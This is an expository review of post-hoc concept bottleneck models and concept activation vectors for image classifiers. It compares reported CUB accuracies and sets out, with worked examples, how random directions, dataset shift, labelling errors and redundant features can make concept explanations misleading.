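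The labelled pictures can come from a different dataset than the task, as they did in most of the experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. For birds, however, the team used CUB's own training images and the 112 attributes of the Koh version. This takes 11,200 labels, whereas labelling all of the roughly 5,900 training images for every attribute takes about 660,000. When the team trained a standard CBM on the same frozen ResNet-18, it needed about 20 times as many labels as PCBM to reach a similar accuracy.

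In their evaluation, the downloaded ResNet-18 classified 61.2% of the test birds correctly, and PCBM classified 58.8%. The standard CBM, which used the full set of labels and jointly trained everything except the backbone, reached 62.9%.

The hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a linear term in the pooled features:

s″_k = s′_k + r_k · z + d_k.

Training holds the concept part fixed and fits r_k and d_k to the true classes, penalizing large values of r_k. On CUB, PCBM-h reached 61.0% accuracy, almost the same as the original network.

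Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labelled pictures. CLIP has both a text encoder and an image encoder, and its text encoding of "stripes" can serve as the concept direction. But as Oikarinen, Das and colleagues point out in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), this works only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder. The pooled features of an ordinary ResNet-18 are not aligned with a text encoder.

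### Label-free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues connect the two by training. They get the concept names from the language model GPT-3 by asking, for example, for the most important features for recognising a given class. They then filter out phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or another concept, and phrases that match none of the training images well according to CLIP. This left 211 concepts for CUB.

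CLIP also supplies the targets. For every training image and every phrase, it gives a similarity, and training adjusts the direction c_j until the scores for concept j follow these similarities across the images. If u_j is the list of scores for concept j on all training images and P_j is the corresponding list of CLIP similarities, the loss is

−Σ_j cos(ū_j³, P̄_j³).

The bar means that each list is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before every entry is cubed. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27, and one that is one standard deviation above counts as 1, so the fit depends mainly on the most extreme images. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any concept whose similarity to its target on validation images is below 0.45. They then fit the last layer with the same kind of penalty as PCBM, tuned to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

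On CUB, the label-free CBM used the same downloaded ResNet-18 as Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The original network reached 76.70% accuracy, a sparse last layer fitted directly to its 512 features reached 75.96%, and the label-free CBM reached 74.31%. Sparsity alone lowered accuracy by 0.74 points, and routing the features through concepts lowered it by another 1.65.

Their Places365 results come from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, not a ResNet-18. Accuracy was 43.68% with a bottleneck of 2,202 concepts, 48.56% without a bottleneck and 38.46% with a sparse layer on the raw features. The bottleneck probably beats the sparse layer because each concept score can combine all 2,048 features, so 30 concept scores can carry more information than 30 single features. Otherwise, the bottleneck hardly restricts the classifier, because there are more concepts than features. The backbone was trained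 to classify objects, so there was no existing scene classifier for the bottleneck to explain.

The scores of a label-free CBM can be only as accurate as the CLIP similarities they are trained to match. If CLIP assigns "curved beak" to every bird that looks like a hawk, training will reproduce that error. The 0.45 cut-off doesn't catch such errors, because it tests whether the scores agree with CLIP, not whether they fit the photographs.

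### VLG-CBM

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, criticise earlier methods for predicting concepts that do not match the image, and for including concepts that no image could show, such as "loud music". They also start from a language model's list of visual features for each class. They give each training image and the list for its class to Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions. A concept gets the label 1 for an image if the detector draws a box for it with a confidence above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They drop any concept that never gets a box, which removes most of the non-visual ones.

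The concept layer learns these surrogate labels o with the binary cross-entropy,

mean BCE(C z, o),

where C is the concept bank and the loss converts the scores to probabilities. Training also includes crops of single boxes, each with only the boxed concept as its label. This gives the detector's location information some influence on the scores. The last layer again has a sparsity penalty and learns from the true classes.

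The labelling procedure can mark a visible concept as absent, because the detector looks only for concepts on the list of the image's own class and every other concept automatically gets a 0. If the language model listed "red crown" for one woodpecker but omitted it for another species with a red crown, all photographs of the second species get the label 0 for that concept, however visible the crown is. The concept layer is then partly learning to recognise the species for which the language model listed the concept.

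Srivastava and colleagues compare models at an equal number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. Across five benchmarks, they report that VLG-CBM beats existing methods by 4.27% to 51.09% with about five concepts per class. Averaged over different numbers of concepts, the margin is 0.45% to 29.78%. These margins compare bottlenecks with one another, so they do not show how much accuracy a bottleneck loses relative to the original network.

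In 2026, *Concepts Worth Having* returned to human labels for part of the work, on the grounds that labels from vision-language models can lower the quality of the concepts. Experts label a small share of the images, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolation, extends these labels to similar images. This method predicted concepts more accurately than models that used only machine labels, even when experts labelled just 1% of the data.

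### OpenCBM, which trains the ResNet-18

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, change the features instead of working with the ones they find. Their OpenCBM starts from ImageNet weights and trains the whole ResNet-18 to classify birds. At the same time, it pulls the features g(x) of each photograph towards P_y, the average CLIP image features of its species:

β₁ CE(ŷ, y) − β₂ cos(P_y, g(x)).

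With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 5, the features are mapped into CLIP's space, which also contains vectors for phrases. To check this mapping, Tan and colleagues removed the direction of each species' name from the last layer. Accuracy for that species fell in about 174 of 200 cases.

After training, they write each class's weight vector v_k as a combination of phrase vectors t_i plus a residual:

v_k = Σ_i α_ki t_i + R_k.

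OpenCBM's method is close to Zhou and colleagues' decomposition, and it explains the network's own last layer. A user can change the list of phrases without retraining. But Tan and colleagues trained the network specifically for this method, so OpenCBM cannot explain an existing classifier.

Tan and colleagues' OpenCBM reached 83.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 they trained. The 83.3% is for the complete last layer, including the residual. To test the concepts alone, they drew phrases at random from an existing list of about 10,000. Accuracy was 44.1% with 5% of the list, 80.3% with 10% and 82.94% with 20%. Ten percent of the list is about 1,000 phrases, and their CLIP model's features have 1,024 dimensions, so that many phrases can nearly span the feature space whatever they describe. The list includes phrases that don't describe birds, such as "small, black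 and white spider" and "color of a deep ocean".

### Comparing the accuracies

The CUB results date from 2022 to 2024 and are best read as a record of that period. They come from three studies with different ResNet-18 baselines, so comparisons within a row are more informative than the ranking across rows.

| Model | Concept source | Backbone | Accuracy | Same study's ResNet-18 without bottleneck |
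|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 112 human-labelled attributes | Frozen | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| PCBM-h | Same, plus a residual path | Frozen | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Standard CBM | 112 attributes, all images labelled | Frozen | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 211 phrases from GPT-3 | Frozen | 74.31% | 76.70% |
| OpenCBM | Any phrases, plus a residual | Trained | 83.3% | 79.9% |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that their label-free CBM outperforms PCBM on CUB. But they report 76.70% accuracy for the original network, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2%, although both groups downloaded it from the same public collection. Differences in how they resized and cropped the photographs could explain the gap, but this is a guess. Each bottleneck scores 2.4 points below its own baseline, so the difference in baselines could account for the label-free CBM's entire 15-point advantage.

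The same problem affects Tan and colleagues' comparison. They compare OpenCBM and their 79.9% baseline with the published 58.8% for PCBM, whose backbone reached 61.2%. Their claim to beat the previous best CBM by 9 points is also based on a comparison of networks trained differently. The gain of 3.4 points over their own ResNet-18 is better evidence that the CLIP features helped.

### From scores to contributions

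A post-hoc CBM explains a prediction with a ranked list of concepts. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn against ranking concepts by their scores alone, because the weights can greatly increase or decrease a concept's effect. They use the weight θ_kj as the importance of concept j for class k, and the product of that weight and the concept's score, θ_kj u_j, as its importance for one image.

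In a made-up example, a model with three concepts classifies birds as cardinals or summer tanagers. Both are red, but the tanager has no pronounced crest. The constant b is −0.5 for the cardinal and 0 for the tanager.

| Concept | Score | Cardinal weight | Cardinal product | Tanager weight | Tanager product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
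| Red plumage | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 1.9 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| Crest | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.40 | −0.8 | −0.80 | 2.20 |

The cardinal's score is 0.60 + 3.00 + 1.40 − 0.5 = 4.50, and the tanager's is 2.95, so the model predicts a cardinal. "Long tail" has the largest concept score but contributes least to the cardinal's total because its weight is small. Red plumage contributes most, so an explanation that ranks concepts by concept score times weight would list it first.

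In the last column, red plumage accounts for only 0.15 of the cardinal's lead of 1.55, because it adds almost as much to the tanager's score as to the cardinal's. The crest distinguishes the two species. Explaining why the model chose cardinal over tanager requires these differences, which the usual list of products doesn't show.

The products also depend on where zero falls on each concept's scale. Suppose we subtract 1.4 from every image's score for red plumage and raise each class's constant by 1.4 times that class's weight for red plumage. All class scores stay the same, but the cardinal's product for red plumage falls from 3.00 to 0.20, and the crest moves to the top of the list. PCBM's scores have no natural zero, because they are dot products without a constant term. VLG-CBM shifts its concept scores to have a mean of zero over the training images before they enter the last layer,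 so each product measures the effect of differing from the average image. This is easier to interpret, but a plainly visible concept contributes nothing if its score equals the training average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also caution that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, because estimating that effect would require accounting for interactions between concepts.

### Accuracy is not agreement

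PCBM, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM all train the last layer to predict the true classes, and their loss does not include the original network's predictions. Suppose the original ResNet-18 mistakes many summer tanagers for cardinals, and a researcher adds a bottleneck to find out why. The loss penalises the new last layer for repeating the mistake. If training succeeds, the bottleneck classifies the tanagers correctly, so it explains its own correct predictions instead of the original network's mistakes.

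A bottleneck can be about as accurate as the original network and still disagree with it on many images. PCBM is right on 58.8% of the CUB test images and the original network on 61.2%. These add up to 120%, so both must be right on at least 20% of the images, but they could disagree on all the others. They can agree on at most 97.6%, because their accuracies differ by 2.4 points. For the label-free CBM, agreement with the original could be anywhere from 51.0% to 97.6%. Actual agreement is probably near the top of both ranges because the classifiers share their features, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm this. The standard CBM on the frozen ResNet-18 is more accurate than the original, so it must disagree with it on at least 1.7% of the images.

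Measuring agreement is simple and needs no labels. The researcher runs both classifiers on held-out images and counts how often they predict the same class. It is useful to report this separately for the images that the original network gets wrong, since fitting to the true classes encourages disagreement there. Two classifiers can also choose the same class with very different confidence, so a comparison of their probabilities gives a stricter test. On a frozen ResNet-18, even the source of any difference is available, because the gap between the two scores for class k is

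s_k − s′_k = (w_k − Σ_j θ_kj c_j) · z + constant.

The vector in brackets is the part of the original weights that the bottleneck fails to reproduce.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked the consistency of PCBM's predictions with PCBM-h's, using a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone on small general-purpose images (CIFAR). The two mostly agreed when PCBM was confident, and PCBM-h's changes corrected mistakes. These results are evidence about the residual path, but they don't show whether the predictions agree with the original classifier's.

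A researcher who wants the bottleneck to agree with the original network can fit the last layer to that network's predictions instead of the true classes. High agreement would show that the new last layer gives similar predictions to the old one, but not that the concepts are named correctly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that a suitable last layer can reproduce the original predictions exactly, even from random directions, if the features lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are concepts.

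A residual path has a similar drawback. Since r_k in PCBM-h can be any vector of 512 numbers, the hybrid can represent every linear classifier on the pooled features, including the original one. PCBM-h keeps PCBM's concept weights, so the list of concepts doesn't change even though part of the decision now bypasses it. The residual path adds 2.2 points of accuracy on CUB. On CIFAR-100 with the CLIP backbone, it adds 16 points, from 52.0% to 68.0%, and the list of concepts leaves out whatever produced that gain.

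The residual can also cancel a concept that the explanation shows as important. Suppose "red plumage" has a direction v of length 1 and a weight of 2 for the cardinal, and r_k contains −2v. Moving the features along v raises the concept's contribution and lowers the residual's by the same amount, so the cardinal's score doesn't change, but the explanation still lists red plumage with a weight of 2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ in PCBM-h, and that the residual may dominate if the concepts are insufficient. The residual can also retain information about a concept that a user has deleted, which limits how well people can edit the model.

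OpenCBM avoids this kind of cancellation because an exact least-squares fit leaves a residual orthogonal to every phrase vector in the list. Moving the features along one of those vectors therefore changes only the concept part of the score. The residual can still account for much of a prediction, so any explanation of a model with a residual path should report the residual's contribution alongside those of the concepts.

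## Theory and controlled tests: concept scores checked against known concepts

The accuracy of a post-hoc CBM can't show whether its concepts have the right names, so researchers have to check the concept scores themselves. This is easiest on the computer-drawn images of Elements. In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues used these images to test several kinds of post-hoc CBM, after working out mathematically when the scores should go wrong. Nicolson and colleagues had earlier used the same images to test CAVs.

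### A definition based on concept error

Schmalwasser and colleagues call the layer that turns features into concept scores the concept projection. By their definition, the projection is faithful if its parameters θ minimise the expected concept error

E[L(π_θ(f(x)), c)],

where f(x) stands for the features of image x, π_θ(f(x)) for its concept scores and c for the concepts that are really there. L is a loss that grows as the scores move away from c. The average runs over the images that the classifier has to sort. If a researcher learns "striped" from pictures of fabric and uses it to explain a bird classifier, the error on birds counts and the error on fabric doesn't.

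This formula does not include the classes, so it defines concept validity rather than causal effect. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) call an explanation faithful if it represents the model's internal computation. Their definition is much closer to attribution faithfulness.

Faithfulness under this definition also depends on which projections are available. If the features barely encode "curved beak", the best linear score might be wrong for 40% of the birds and still count as faithful, because no other linear score does better. The size of the error therefore matters, as well as whether it is the smallest possible.

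### Why random directions can classify well

Suppose a network has three features and the third always equals the sum of the first two, so that a = (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂). We draw two directions at random, (1, −1, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and call them "curved beak" and "red wing". Their scores are

u₁ = 3z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = −z₁.

Solving these equations for the original values gives z₁ = −u₂ and z₂ = u₁ + 3u₂. If the original class weights were (1, 2, 1), the class score was 2z₁ + 3z₂, which equals 3u₁ + 7u₂. For a photograph with features (1, 2, 3), the original score is 8. The two concept scores are 5 and −1, which give the same class score, 3 × 5 + 7 × (−1) = 8. An explanation would list +15 for "curved beak" and −7 for "red wing", which add up to the correct score even though neither number has anything to do with beaks or wings.

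Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. Assume that the d features of every image lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so a = Uz, where U is a d × m matrix with orthonormal columns and z is a list of m numbers. A random K × d matrix P produces the concept scores

u = Pa = PUz.

If K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1. The pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ then recovers z from the scores, and multiplying by U gives back the features:

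a = U(PU)⁺u.

Feeding these into the original last layer, with weights W and constants b, gives the original class scores:

s = WU(PU)⁺u + b.

This is a linear function of the concept scores, so the linear last layer of a post-hoc CBM can represent it, although a strong sparsity penalty may prevent that. The proof also covers scores that pass through an invertible function such as tanh, if the class layer first inverts the function.

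ResNet-18's pooled features have d = 512 dimensions. If the features of bird photographs filled only 100 of them, 112 random directions could reproduce every prediction of the original network, and a researcher could label those directions with the 112 CUB attributes in any order. If the features filled all 512 dimensions, exact recovery would need 512 directions, but the approximation would improve gradually as directions were added. Srivastava and colleagues proved that the expected error of K random directions falls linearly with K and reaches zero at K = d. In the simplest case, where the features vary equally in every direction, K random directions capture on average K/512 of the squared length of a class's weight vector. That is 22% for 112 directions and 41% for 211, the number of concepts in the label-free CBM for birds. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others,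 which makes approximation easier.

Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that features probably lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, not in a flat subspace. A theorem on random projections of such surfaces implies that the number of directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m but only logarithmically with the feature space's dimension d. However, recovering the features may then require a nonlinear classifier, and PCBM and its successors use a linear last layer. The flat case is therefore more relevant to these models, but the curved case gives a reason to expect that projecting onto a few hundred directions loses little information.

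To test the argument, they drew random directions, scaled each to length 1, froze them and trained only a sparse linear last layer on the resulting scores. For CUB they used the pooled features of a ResNet-18, which they describe as pretrained on ImageNet, and for CIFAR-100 they used CLIP's ResNet-50. On both datasets, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random directions grew. Post-hoc CBMs with real concepts, taken from Broden, from a public knowledge base or from GPT-3, were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. A linear decoder also reconstructed the features from the random scores with less error as directions were added, as the explanation predicts.

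They credit a reproduction study of PCBM, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, with observing the same effect earlier. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "linearity problem" that lets recent CBMs bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

The learned concepts may still be valid, but high accuracy doesn't show that they are, because a random concept bank can reach it too. Accuracy is more informative when each class may use only a few concepts. In the equal-variation case, five random directions capture about 1% of a weight vector, which is a good reason to compare models at about five active concepts per class, as Srivastava and colleagues do. A last layer that can choose its five from a large random bank will still capture more than 1%.

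### Concepts learned from other pictures

Concept scores can be invalid when the probe dataset differs from the images of the task, a problem called covariate shift. "Striped" means the same for wallpaper and woodpeckers, but their images produce different features, so a direction that separates striped from plain wallpaper may not separate striped from plain birds.

Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a bound from a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues on learning across datasets:

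J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d̂ + Ω + λ.

J_task is the expected absolute concept error on the task's images, and J_aux is the same error on the probe dataset. The divergence d̂ measures how different the two sets of images are. Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on the two datasets.

The divergence is easy to estimate. A researcher trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell from an image's features which dataset it came from. If the discriminator is wrong on a share e of held-out images, then

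d̂ ≈ 2(1 − 2e).

When e = 0.5, the discriminator does no better than chance, so the estimate is 0 and the bound adds nothing for the shift. When e = 0.05, it nearly always identifies the dataset correctly, so the estimate is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the bound adds 0.9 to the error on the probe dataset.

Adding 0.9 makes the bound almost useless as a guarantee. For yes-or-no concepts and scores between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1, so a concept with an error of 0.02 on the probe images could have any error up to 0.92 on the task. The bound is most useful when the discriminator fails, because the shift can then do little harm. A difference that the discriminator easily recognises may also be harmless. If all the probe images are slightly darker than the bird photographs and brightness doesn't affect the "striped" score, the discriminator will succeed but the concept will still transfer.

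Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the concept has the same meaning in both datasets. But a shared meaning only ensures that one labelling rule is correct for both, and a linear score on frozen features may be unable to reproduce that rule on both. If stripes on wallpaper activate one group of channels and stripes on feathers activate another, λ could be large, and the discriminator would not detect it.

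The estimate ranked probe datasets well in their tests. They compared four sets of Elements images in all pairings and found a correlation above 0.9 between the estimated divergence and the actual change in concept error. For CUB and Broden, with concepts matched by hand, the correlation was above 0.85. This second result is harder to interpret because two datasets give only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself. Some matches are also loose, such as "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden, so the concept's meaning changes along with the images.

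The training sets for the CUB test may also have increased the errors. Positive examples came from the source dataset and negative examples from the target dataset, to imitate a researcher who has no labelled examples of the concept in the target images. When Broden is the source and CUB the target, every positive picture for "beak" is therefore from Broden and every negative one from CUB. A CAV can separate them by Broden's style of picture, without detecting beaks. The easier the datasets are to tell apart, the more likely the CAV is to rely on style, so the experiment would produce a correlation between divergence and error even if beaks looked the same in both.

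### Concept labels from another model

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM avoid this shift by labelling the task's own images with CLIP or an object detector. The risk is then that the surrogate labels are wrong. Let δ be the surrogate label minus the true label. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for a linear projection trained to the best fit with a standard loss such as cross-entropy, the surrogate labels lead to the same solution as the true ones if

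mean(δ_k f_j) = 0

for every concept k and every feature j. This holds if the labels are right. It also holds if they are wrong in a way that is unrelated to the features.

In a made-up example, a model labels four photographs for "boat", none of which shows a boat. One channel of the network responds strongly to water.

| Photograph | Water channel | Unrelated error | Product | Systematic error | Product |
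|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sea | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Street | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Forest | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The errors are equally large in both cases. The unrelated errors have a mean product of 0, so they don't pull the "boat" direction towards the water channel or away from it. The systematic errors have a mean product of 0.2, and training on them gives the water channel too much weight, so the resulting score will be high for an empty lake. More photographs wouldn't help, because they would contain the same mistake.

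For yes-or-no labels, random mistakes cancel less exactly than this. If a labeller flips 25% of the labels at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The average error is therefore −0.25 when the concept is present and +0.25 when it is absent, so the error is correlated with any feature that encodes the concept, and the condition strictly fails. But the damage is mild, because the scores only shrink to about 0.75 and 0.25, which are still on the correct sides of a 0.5 cut-off.

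The proof also assumes that training has no penalty and reaches the best fit. It doesn't directly cover the label-free CBM, whose loss compares cubed, standardised scores.

### The results on Elements

For their main test, Schmalwasser and colleagues used a small convolutional network with five layers, not a ResNet-18, and placed the bottleneck after the third layer. They trained the network on pictures with several objects, then used the post-hoc CBM for a different task, classifying pictures of a single object. The ten concepts are three colours, four shapes and three textures, which combine into 36 classes.

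The experiments varied the source of the concept labels. For PCBM, the labels were always correct but the pictures differed. In the set closest to the task, each picture showed one object. Two intermediate sets had pictures of several objects. In one, all the objects had the concept, and in the other, at least one did. The set furthest from the task contained material such as abstract patterns. The other models used the task's own pictures with imperfect labels, which were either true labels with 25% flipped at random or labels from CLIP, the vision model DINOv3 or the object detector Grounding DINO.

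Each model then classified the pictures twice, once with the usual last layer trained on its own concept scores and once with the true rule that connects concepts with classes. Under this rule, a picture belongs to "red striped square" if it is red, striped and square. Unlike a trained last layer, the true rule can't compensate for wrong concept scores.

| Source of the concepts | Cosine with reference direction | Concept accuracy, source | Concept accuracy, task | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
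|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-distribution pictures | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% flipped | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP labels | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
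| DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Detector labels | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The out-of-distribution row matters most for anyone who learns concepts from one dataset and applies them to another. The concept classifiers reach an accuracy of 0.98 on pictures like those they were trained on but only 0.77 on the task's pictures, and the true rule classifies 21% of the task's pictures correctly. Two common checks would miss this problem. One tests the concept classifiers on pictures like their training pictures, and the other tests the finished model on the task, where it classifies every picture correctly.

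An accuracy of 0.77 may still overstate how well the model recognises concepts. Every object has exactly three of the ten concepts, so a model that marked every concept as absent would score 0.70 if all pictures count equally. The model that learned from several objects sharing a concept scores exactly 0.70. Its cut-off for "striped" probably suits pictures with several striped objects, so a picture with only one never reaches it. But its directions are nearly perfect, with a cosine of 0.97, and applying the true rule to its scores gets 99% of the classes right, which makes sense if the rule only has to find the highest-scoring colour, shape and texture. Concept accuracy at a fixed cut-off can therefore be low even when the scores rank the pictures correctly. The same may be true of the CLIP and DINOv3 models, which fall below 0.70 but do far better than chance under the true rule.

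With 25% of the labels flipped, the model's predictions match 75% of its training labels, as they would if it had ignored the noise. Its concept accuracy and its class accuracy under the true rule are both 0.98. This supports the claim that random labelling mistakes do little harm.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured leakage in the PCBM models and found that models with more valid concept scores do not necessarily leak less. On one measure, leakage was 0.56 for the model trained on the task's own pictures, which had zero concept error, and 0.41 for the out-of-distribution model. Valid scores can still leak because a trained last layer can use small differences between two scores that are both clearly above the cut-off. If the true rule replaces the trained layer, this measure is zero by definition, even for badly invalid scores.

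### A perfect score along the wrong direction

The reference direction comes from training on the task's full training set with true labels. If random errors cancelled, we would expect the model with flipped labels to have a similar direction. But the cosine between the two directions is only 0.02, so they are almost at right angles, even though the model with flipped labels recognises the concepts with 98% accuracy.

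The three-feature network from the random-direction example suggests an explanation. Its third feature always equals the sum of the other two, z₁ and z₂. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the score z₁, and the direction (0, −1, 1) gives −z₂ + (z₁ + z₂), which is also z₁. The two directions are at right angles, but their scores agree on every image. When features are redundant, many directions give the same scores, and the training method determines which one a model ends up with. Fitting random flips can also add many small components to the direction, and these hardly affect the scores of new pictures.

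A low cosine is therefore weak evidence of an invalid concept when the two directions come from different training methods. All four models with imperfect labels have cosines between 0.02 and 0.05, including the one that works almost perfectly, so the cosine cannot distinguish the good models from the bad ones. The cosine is more informative for the PCBM models, which use the same method as the reference. Its drop from 0.96 to 0.47 agrees with the drop under the true rule.

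Because of this mismatch, two directions that give equal scores on normal pictures can have very different effects when added to the features, as in TCAV and many editing methods. In the example, with class weights (1, 2, 1), a small step ε along (1, 0, 0) raises the class score by ε, while the same step along (0, −1, 1) lowers it by ε. Pahde and colleagues also found that a vector that detects a concept well can give misleading results when used to test sensitivity.

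### Why the detector ranks both first and last

The gap between the trained last layer and the true rule is largest for the detector. The trained layer classifies every picture correctly, while the true rule reaches an accuracy of 0.04, against a chance level of 1/36, or 0.028. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring systematic labelling errors by the average absolute correlation between errors and features, which is 0.142 for the detector, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They conclude that the detector is the preferable labeller by this criterion, but accuracy under the true rule ranks the three in exactly the opposite order.

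The differences in correlation are small, so the ranking may not mean much. The measure also ignores the size of the errors, although by Schmalwasser and colleagues' own theory, errors do harm when they are both large and systematic. For example, a detector that never finds stripes has an error of −1 for every striped picture and 0 for every other, so its error correlates with a feature only as strongly as stripes do. If the network spreads "striped" over many features, each of these correlations is weak, even though the labels contain no information about stripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the detector had trouble finding the concepts in these pictures.

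The class accuracy of 0.04 may in turn make the concept scores look worse than they are. The paper reports that the detector labelled "triangle" and "blue" without error. If all combinations are equally common, a rule that got these two right and guessed the rest would be correct on 1/9 of the pictures, or 0.11. The true rule does worse than that, so something must have kept it from using the good scores. One possible reason is that the scores are on different scales. If "red" always scores higher than "blue", the rule will label every object red, even if the "blue" score separates blue objects well from others. This would also explain how concept accuracy can be 0.85 while class accuracy is close to chance.

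Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the detector's difficulties to its training on natural photographs, which look very different from geometric shapes on a white background. The same objection applies to CLIP. The experiment shows that a trained last layer can hide very poor concept labels, but it does not estimate how poor the labels would be for birds.

They therefore repeated the error analysis on CUB, using the first 50 concepts and treating people's attribute labels as the truth. CLIP, DINOv3 and the detector made systematic mistakes on photographs too, as the errors of all three were significantly correlated with the network's features. Randomly flipping 40% of the human labels instead produced only about as many significant correlations as expected by chance.

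It is less clear how much these mistakes matter. The analysis tests about 25,600 correlations, one for each pair of 50 concepts and 512 features. Even with a strict correction for that many tests, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant in a sample of 6,000 photographs. People's labels also contain mistakes, so the model may have been right in some of the "surrogate errors". A test against the true rule, like the one on Elements, would be better evidence of actual harm, but the CUB analysis covers only the labels and their correlations.

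### Testing concept vectors with known concepts

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements to study three properties of CAVs that can make TCAV misleading. They used a small six-layer convolutional network for Elements and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs. They left the last convolutional layer of each network out of the analysis, where a single CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

They first asked whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers have the same effect. Let g be the part of the network between the layers. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

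g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂

for every activation a. This is almost impossible in a network that sets negative numbers to zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed step in the later layer matches both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if g is the sum of a linear function and a periodic one that repeats exactly along v₁. They also searched for the best matching vector by optimisation and still found an error, although CAVs for the same concept matched better than random vectors did.

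TCAV scores can therefore change with the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. On ImageNet, the concept "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer of the ResNet-50, but no influence in earlier layers.

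To find out how common such conflicts are, they calculated

|2(p − 0.5)|,

where p is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. If six of eight layers are above it, the value is 0.5, and if all eight agree, it is 1. The mean was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on ImageNet, so layers mostly agree. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class on Elements, and 14% on ImageNet, had a value of 0.5 or less. A TCAV score from one chosen layer is thus usually representative, but someone who reports dozens of them should expect several that another layer would contradict.

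The entanglement experiment compared networks trained on three versions of Elements. In the first version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, only triangles could be red and all triangles were red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related in the first network and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

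The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, but "red" got a high TCAV score for it in the network trained on pictures where only triangles could be red. Nicolson and colleagues think this network is unlikely to have used colour, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle, and triangles also came in other colours. They attribute the score to the overlap between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

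I find this convincing about the CAV but less so about the network. The probe pictures for "red" contained only combinations found in the dataset, so in this version they all showed red triangles. A CAV trained on them is unlikely to separate colour from shape. But perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red. Since every red object in its training was a triangle, red might still raise its score for triangles. Comparing the class scores for the same striped triangle drawn in red and in blue would show whether it does, and this is easy with drawn images.

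CAVs can also reflect the absence of other concepts. In the version with three colours, the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", because an object can have only one colour. This effect was weaker with six colours. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such clear patterns occur in photographs, where few concepts exclude each other so strictly.

The third property is that CAVs can depend on position. Before pooling, a CAV has separate entries for each place in the picture. When the probe pictures showed stripes only on the left, the entries for the right side were close to zero. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and found high TCAV scores for "stripes on the left", while "stripes on the right" often did no better than random vectors. This was the correct result, and they suggest using such CAVs to test whether a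 network's predictions depend on position. But if a probe dataset happens to show a concept mostly on one side, its CAV tests a narrower concept than the one it is named after.

A CAV on ResNet-18's pooled features has no separate entries for each position, so it can't depend on position in this way. Individual channels may still respond more strongly to objects in certain positions, but a map of the CAV's entries would no longer show this.

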